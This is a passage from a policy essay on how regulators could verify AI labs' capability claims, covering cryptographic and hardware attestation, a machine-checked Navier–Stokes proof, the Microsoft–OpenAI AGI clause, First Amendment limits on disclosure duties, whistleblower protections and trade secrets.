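Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust either the lab or the examiner. The lab loads its encrypted model into a protected part of a chip, the examiner loads the hidden tasks, and neither can read the other's material. The chip runs the test, then uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a record identifying the exact program and model. Changing even one weight would change the model's identifying code, so the lab couldn't substitute a stronger model later without detection.

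Producing a signed record of a model's answers requires suitable chips, software that both sides have inspected, and trust in the manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly secure chips. The record also proves only that this model gave these answers, not that the tasks were a fair sample or that the lab hadn't trained the model on similar ones.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The lab publishes a hash of one set of weights, then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But creating the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is hard to use on a frontier model that may work for hours on one problem. It also misses the same things that secure hardware misses.

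### What a machine-checked proof settles

Outsiders can check a lab's results most completely in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

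A computer has checked the proof. Someone writes every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The result of the check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how the proof was produced. People still have to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the intended theorem. For example, OpenAI's theorem includes an outside force, while Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge published a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without one on November 20. The headline "AI solves Navier–Stokes" would fit both results, but the formal statements show the difference.

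The checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not what OpenAI's system can do on its own. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. A customer who bought access to one agent would have a very different product. An examiner would need OpenAI's computing records to confirm these figures. The examiner would also need people's instructions to the agents, any suggestions they made along the way, and the failed attempts to find out how much people helped.

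The proof also can't show who had the idea first. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. Dated drafts could show when Buckmaster had the idea, and training records could show whether OpenAI had used the prompts. But no record could rule out that someone mentioned the method in conversation, so an examiner might have to leave that part of the dispute open.

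A regulator should split a claim like "our AI solved Navier–Stokes by itself" into parts. Mathematicians can check the proof on their own. The regulator should focus on whether the AI did it by itself, because only someone with access to the lab can check that.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

One private agreement tied verification to a capability claim. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had achieved AGI, which would weaken Microsoft's rights to its technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might do so too early. Under a new agreement announced by Microsoft (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

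OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 either way.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. An earlier contract had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). That definition is easier to check than most because accountants could do it, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A very profitable chatbot might meet it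 when a more capable system that its owner gave away would not.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, the announced terms no longer gave anyone a reason to verify that AGI had been reached.

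Two companies with billions of dollars at stake agreed to let an expert panel judge a capability claim, then rewrote the contract so that much less depended on the outcome. Their reasons were probably commercial, but a regulator verifying claims of AGI would face the same difficulty as the panel and couldn't avoid it by renegotiating. The regulator would do better to reject the term "AGI" and ask the lab for a specific task, score or result.

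### A procedure for the timelines post

No current law would let a regulator investigate the post "We saw a result tonight that changes our timelines." A new law could, and the elements of such a law already exist. Suppose the post spreads widely, the lab's official account reposts it, and the stock prices of several other companies fall sharply the next morning. A regulator with the power to ask about such rumours could proceed as follows.

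1. **Notice, day 1.** The regulator privately asks the lab whether the post refers to one of its models and whether the lab stands behind the common reading, that the model has made a major advance. The lab has two working days to answer. If the post was a joke or the result came from elsewhere, the lab tells the public and the case ends.
2. **Filing, by day 10.** If the lab stands behind the post, it files the evidence in confidence, with the same details that a test registry would require. It includes earlier runs of the same test, and an executive signs the file.
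3. **Check, by day 25.** Two or three examiners visit the lab. They compare the file with the original logs and rerun part of the test on hidden tasks.
4. **Finding, by day 30.** The lab has three days to correct factual errors. The regulator then publishes a few sentences saying what the post referred to and whether the evidence supports it.

For example, the file might describe a mathematics test in which the unreleased model solved 45 of 50 problems. The logs show that the model had up to 50 attempts at each problem, and that the lab counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The examiners bring 100 new problems of similar difficulty, and the model solves 31 with one attempt at each. They then pick 20 of these problems at random and allow 50 attempts at each. The model solves 17, or 85%, which is close enough to the lab's 90% for luck to explain the difference.

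The public finding could be short: "The post referred to a mathematics test of an unreleased model. The result is genuine, but the model had up to 50 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, it solved 31 of 100 similar problems." Investors and customers would learn the most important fact without rivals learning how the lab built the model.

Thirty days is slow for a stock market that reacts within hours. Investors would benefit most from the answer due on day 3, since it would stop a false rumour. The later steps would matter more to customers and officials, who make decisions over months.

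If the result were dangerous, such as a new way to break encryption, the regulator would delay publishing its finding until the people responsible for the affected systems had repaired them. It should also keep every notice secret until it publishes the finding, because a public notice without a finding would hint that the result was dangerous. The regulator could report once a year how many findings it had held back.

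### Cost, leaks and expertise

The computing cost would be modest. In Thomas Bloom's test of AI on open Erdős problems, each attempt had a budget of $300. At that price, the 100 single attempts in the example would cost up to $30,000, and the 20 problems with 50 attempts each would cost up to $300,000. Twenty such investigations a year would cost less than $7 million, which a fee on the largest labs could easily cover. Skilled people's time is scarcer, and every investigation would take some of the lab's engineers away from other work, possibly including safety work. A regulator should therefore investigate only a few widely believed claims.

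Leaks are a more serious worry. An agency that collected test results, logs and model details from every leading lab would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The best protection is to collect very little. The examiners in the example work at the lab and never take the model away. They could leave the logs there too, and keep only their notes and a cryptographic hash of the logs, which would later show whether the lab had altered them. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Examiners would also learn things that could move share prices, so the law should forbid them to trade shares in AI companies.

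Critics can fairly doubt that officials have the skill to check labs' claims. Under SB 53, reports go to an emergency management office, and labs can pay far more than any government. The UK's institute shows that a public body can recruit capable evaluators, but building it took deliberate effort. California is trying another route by licensing private organisations. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a commission that would set standards for AI auditors and could suspend them or remove them from the register. A regulator could pay such organisations itself, so that they would not depend on the lab for their fees.

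Even with better examiners, a lab might welcome an investigation, because "the regulator confirmed it" would be excellent advertising. It might even encourage a vague post in the hope of starting one. The regulator should therefore choose its own cases, refuse requests from labs, and always publish the conditions along with the result. A lab could still quote "the result is genuine" and leave out the 50 attempts, but anyone could look up the full finding.

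## Free speech, secrecy and the risk of silence

A regulator who could question a lab about the timelines post could make it explain a sentence one of its employees chose to write. Opponents of a disclosure duty have three strong arguments: it may violate free speech rights, it may lead labs to say less, and the disclosures may not help anyone.

### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts most readily accept forced disclosures of plain facts about something for sale. Much of what labs say about AI is science, prediction or politics, so opponents argue that a broad disclosure duty would be unconstitutional.

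A law's chances depend on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
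- **Zauderer review** is the easiest to pass. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

The last test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio require him to add this. A duty on capability claims can similarly require a company to add a fact missing from its own advertising. For example, OpenAI could have to state alongside its 25% score on FrontierMath that customers might get less computing power.

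In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court made Zauderer review harder to obtain. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply the Zauderer test, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. It also objected to a separate notice for unlicensed centres, which would have added 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, to a billboard that said "Choose Life". A lab could make the same complaint about a compulsory label on the timelines post, because the post has nine words and the label modelled on Canada's mining rule has 15.

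Later courts have extended the idea of controversy to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite cases in which courts ruled against cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring labs to declare whether a model is AGI would probably meet the same objection.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The leading case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, covering its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due.

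On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test, because the law has little to do with misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

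xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California's attorney general replied that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, also supported the law. Its brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about products. The court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

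Bernal's reasoning may help supporters of a disclosure duty triggered by public claims. AB 2013 applies to developers that have said nothing misleading, while a duty to explain an announced score would be much closer to the original Zauderer case.

The Ninth Circuit gave a better indication of its views on November 9, when it ruled on two California climate laws in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarise the ruling. The judges were divided and decided only which side was likely to win. The last column of the table shows a possible equivalent disclosure for a lab.

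| What companies had to disclose | The court's view | A lab's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Facts that matter to investors, so probably constitutional | The score, the model version and the number of attempts |
| Emissions of their suppliers and customers | Mostly about other people's conduct, so probably unconstitutional | What customers will do with the model |
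| How climate change might affect their business | Predictions and value judgments, so probably unconstitutional | When the lab expects to build AGI |

Supporters of existing safety laws should also worry about the bottom row, since SB 53 requires large labs to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A lab can base much of such an assessment on tests of its own model, so a court might treat it more like the top row.

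The ruling poses a more direct problem for a duty on capability claims. California had argued that its emissions law would prevent misleading environmental advertising. The court rejected this justification because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change. The few known errors in capability claims, such as Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems, don't show that labs routinely mislead people either.

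Lawmakers could collect better evidence or rely on the justification the court accepted, which was giving investors accurate information. The court refused to limit that justification to companies with publicly traded shares, so it could apply to OpenAI. But the judges had studies showing that compulsory reporting reduced emissions by 7% to 8%. Nobody can yet produce similar figures for capability claims, because the main frontier AI laws don't impose a reporting duty on them.

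### Telling a regulator instead of the public

Courts look for three signs that speech is commercial: it is an advertisement, it refers to a particular product, and the speaker has an economic motive. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has all three. The timelines post isn't an advertisement and doesn't name a product, and its author may have written it out of excitement rather than for profit. A mathematics paper by a lab's researchers is even further from advertising. In 2013, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a drug company's lawsuit over a journal article that favoured a rival's drug. The court reasoned that conclusions about unsettled scientific questions are more like opinions than facts.

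The details a lab would have to add, such as the number of attempts, are plain facts, but courts also consider the kind of speech they must be added to. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1988 because the fundraisers had to give the figure during an appeal that the First Amendment fully protected. The Court suggested that the fundraisers could instead file their figures with the state, which could then publish them.

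The Ninth Circuit drew on that suggestion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to report large price increases, and the reasons for them, to a state agency that posts most of the information online. The court upheld the requirement, noting that a yearly report is less of a burden than putting the same facts in every television advertisement. The judges were inclined to reserve strict scrutiny for reports that force a company to make political or ideological statements, but they left the question open because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny.

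This favours having the regulator publish a short finding in its own name, because the researcher's post would stay unchanged. But Oregon's law concerned drugs already on sale, so a lab could argue that facts about an unreleased model aren't commercial. The climate ruling weakens that argument, because it treated information that matters to investors as commercial even when it wasn't about a product.

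A law that requires companies to give opinions isn't safe from a free speech challenge just because the opinions go in a report to the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report to the state on how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The same year, the court applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses judge, in confidential reports, whether their services might harm children.

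A regulator should therefore ask, "Did this post refer to a test of your model, and how many attempts did the model make?" Asking whether the lab agreed that the model had made a "major advance" would be harder to defend in court, because that calls for a judgment. Careful questions would probably allow most of the duty to survive a legal challenge, but "changes our timelines" is an opinion about the future, and a court may never let a regulator demand the reasoning behind it.

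### Whether labs would say less

Labs don't have to talk about their unreleased models. If every claim brings paperwork, they may make fewer claims, and the most useful ones, such as warnings, could disappear before the promotional ones. Suppose explaining a claim costs $1 million in staff time and delays. A lab trying to raise $20 billion will pay that to announce a record score, but it has much less reason to pay it to warn that its new model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

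Past rules offer only indirect evidence on whether disclosure duties would make labs say less in public. Most companies kept talking after Regulation FD, but that rule restricts private remarks, not public ones. Canada's mining rule is a closer comparison, and mining companies still announce their discoveries under it. But they need investors, so this mainly suggests that labs would keep announcing good news.

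Some silence would do no harm. If the duty discouraged the timelines post, readers would lose a sentence they couldn't interpret anyway. But if labs replaced specific claims with hints to avoid the duty, readers would have less to check than they do now.

A duty triggered by capabilities avoids part of this problem. The lab would have to report when a model reached a defined level, such as the ability to attack well-defended computer networks, whether or not anyone at the lab had mentioned it. Such a duty could have covered Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's files leaked. But if the duty begins when a test reveals a dangerous ability, a lab has a reason to skip the test or put little effort into it, so the law would also have to require tests at fixed times.

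| | Triggered by a claim | Triggered by a capability |
|---|---|---|
| How a lab could avoid it | Say nothing, or only hint | Skip the test, or make little effort |
| What it would miss | Models the lab never mentions | Exaggerations about harmless abilities, and dangers nobody thought to list |
| Effect on warnings | May discourage them | Small, because the lab must report anyway |
| Free speech | Strongest when it completes a sales pitch | The lab has made no claim to correct, so the government needs another justification |

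The two triggers can work together. If a lab had already reported a dangerous ability to the regulator, the law could let it warn the public about that ability without filing anything more. A lab that announced a new mathematics record would still have to explain it. A general exemption for warnings would be a mistake, because labs could present their boasts as warnings.

This arrangement would still not stop labs from hinting. A power to ask labs about widespread rumours would help in a few prominent cases, but labs would have good reason to keep most hints too small to prompt a question.

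### Employees who raise concerns

Some of the most important warnings come from a lab's own staff. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" in an open letter. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

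A duty that treated every employee's post as the lab's own claim would make this worse, because it would give labs a legal excuse to forbid such posts. This is another reason to limit the duty to statements the lab has authorised or adopted. A regulator could still ask about the timelines post if it caused a widespread rumour, but the law should bar the lab from punishing the researcher because the regulator asked.

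Current law protects employees mainly when they report lawbreaking to the right people. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important protection for staff at frontier labs. The section bars employers from retaliating against someone who reports a violation of any law to the government or within the company, but it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. Federal law also lets employees reveal trade secrets, but only in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and only to report a suspected violation of law.

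SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the law covers fewer workers and protects fewer kinds of disclosure than SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety and cancel any contract that waived this protection. It probably wouldn't protect someone who told a journalist or reported a highly speculative fear. In December 2025, Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term.

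A disclosure duty for capability claims would widen the existing protection without a new whistleblower law. Suppose a lab had to file an honest account of a mathematics score it had announced, and the lab left out several failed runs. An employee who told the authorities would be reporting a violation, so section 1102.5 would apply. Today, the employee would have to argue that the exaggeration broke a more general law, such as the ban on securities fraud.

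Insiders could also catch deceptions that examiners would miss. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, even though it already receives detailed filings from the companies it regulates.

None of these whistleblower laws would clearly protect employees who speak publicly. If the researcher had written, "We saw a result tonight that frightens me," the lab might have been free to fire them. Protecting all such posts would be risky, since a rival could pay an employee to publish a valuable secret and present it as a warning. A confidential channel to the regulator is a reasonable compromise, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the regulator is ignoring the danger.

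### Disclosures that nobody uses

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize mandated disclosure in general. They argue that it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them properly, and people read them, understand them and make better decisions. People also receive far more disclosures than they can read. For example, borrowers taking out a US federal home loan can face 50 different forms.

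Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were less pessimistic after studying 18 disclosure policies. They found that disclosure can work if it changes what people choose and companies then respond to those choices. One of their successful examples is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants display in the window, where people see it as they decide whether to go in. But even simple grades can have side effects. The law professor Daniel Ho found that New York's grading system drew inspectors away from more serious health hazards to settle disputes about grades.

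*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Ho co-wrote, identifies three common gaps in AI disclosure laws. A duty on capability claims could have all three.

The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. A novelist can't learn from AB 2013's summaries whether a model trained on a particular book, and nobody can learn from them whether it trained on a benchmark's questions, which could make its score meaningless. To find out, an outsider would need to search the training data for those questions. The drafters of a law on capability claims should therefore start with the question that disclosure needs to answer. If customers need to know whether they will get the announced performance, the lab should disclose its settings and the number of attempts, and it can leave out a long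 description of its training data.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. Food labeling, the model for the "nutrition labels" that advocates often propose for AI, has had this problem. In 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the food products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

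AB 2013 doesn't put any particular agency in charge of enforcement, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest summary of training data could help copyright owners sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to break the law. A lab might similarly fear that an honest account of failed tests would help investors sue. Lawmakers could bar investors from using such accounts in court, but that would weaken the lawsuits that already discourage false claims.

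An "impact gap" appears when a company complies with a law in a way that defeats its purpose. After the United States required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to face a penalty for listing too much than for listing too little. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Labs could respond to a disclosure duty by adding "results may vary" to every claim, and readers would soon stop noticing it.

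Shen and colleagues recommend a clear goal, a standard format, and one agency with enough money to enforce the rules. They also want disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can interpret for everyone else. This approach suits capability claims better than training data, because the most useful facts about a claim fit in a few lines. A customer can understand "With one attempt, it solved 31 of 100 similar problems," and a journalist can compare that figure with another lab's. But no format can make investors care about a correction, and some will buy shares because of the original post and never read it.

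### Trade secrets and smaller companies

Companies often object that disclosure will expose their secrets. In Oregon, drug makers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 price reports by May 2020, more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to figures cited in the Stolfi case. The agency may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but it had never done so by the time of the ruling in August 2025. The exposure that companies feared had not happened, and the reports available to the public had thousands of gaps.

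Labs would probably claim secrecy for their scaffolding and computing budgets, which are often the facts readers most need. One solution is to require less precise disclosures. For example, a lab that has announced a score could be required to say whether customers will get the same computing budget, without giving the amount. Unless the result was too dangerous to discuss at all, the law could require labs to publish that answer and the number of attempts, and to send more sensitive details to the regulator.

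Large labs can easily afford all this. In the example of the mathematics test, the regulator's checks would cost up to $330,000 in computing. Anthropic earned that much in less than three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a company that earns $5 million a year, it would be almost 7% of annual revenue. If small companies had to pay for such checks themselves, a rule meant to restrain the biggest labs could protect those labs from competition.

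SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and a duty on capability claims could do the same. But a small company's claim can also matter a great deal, as DeepSeek's reported training costs did to Nvidia's shareholders. Lawmakers could let the regulator investigate a small company when its claim has effects on that scale, and have the regulator pay for the computing the investigation needs. The company would still have to spare some of its few engineers to answer questions.
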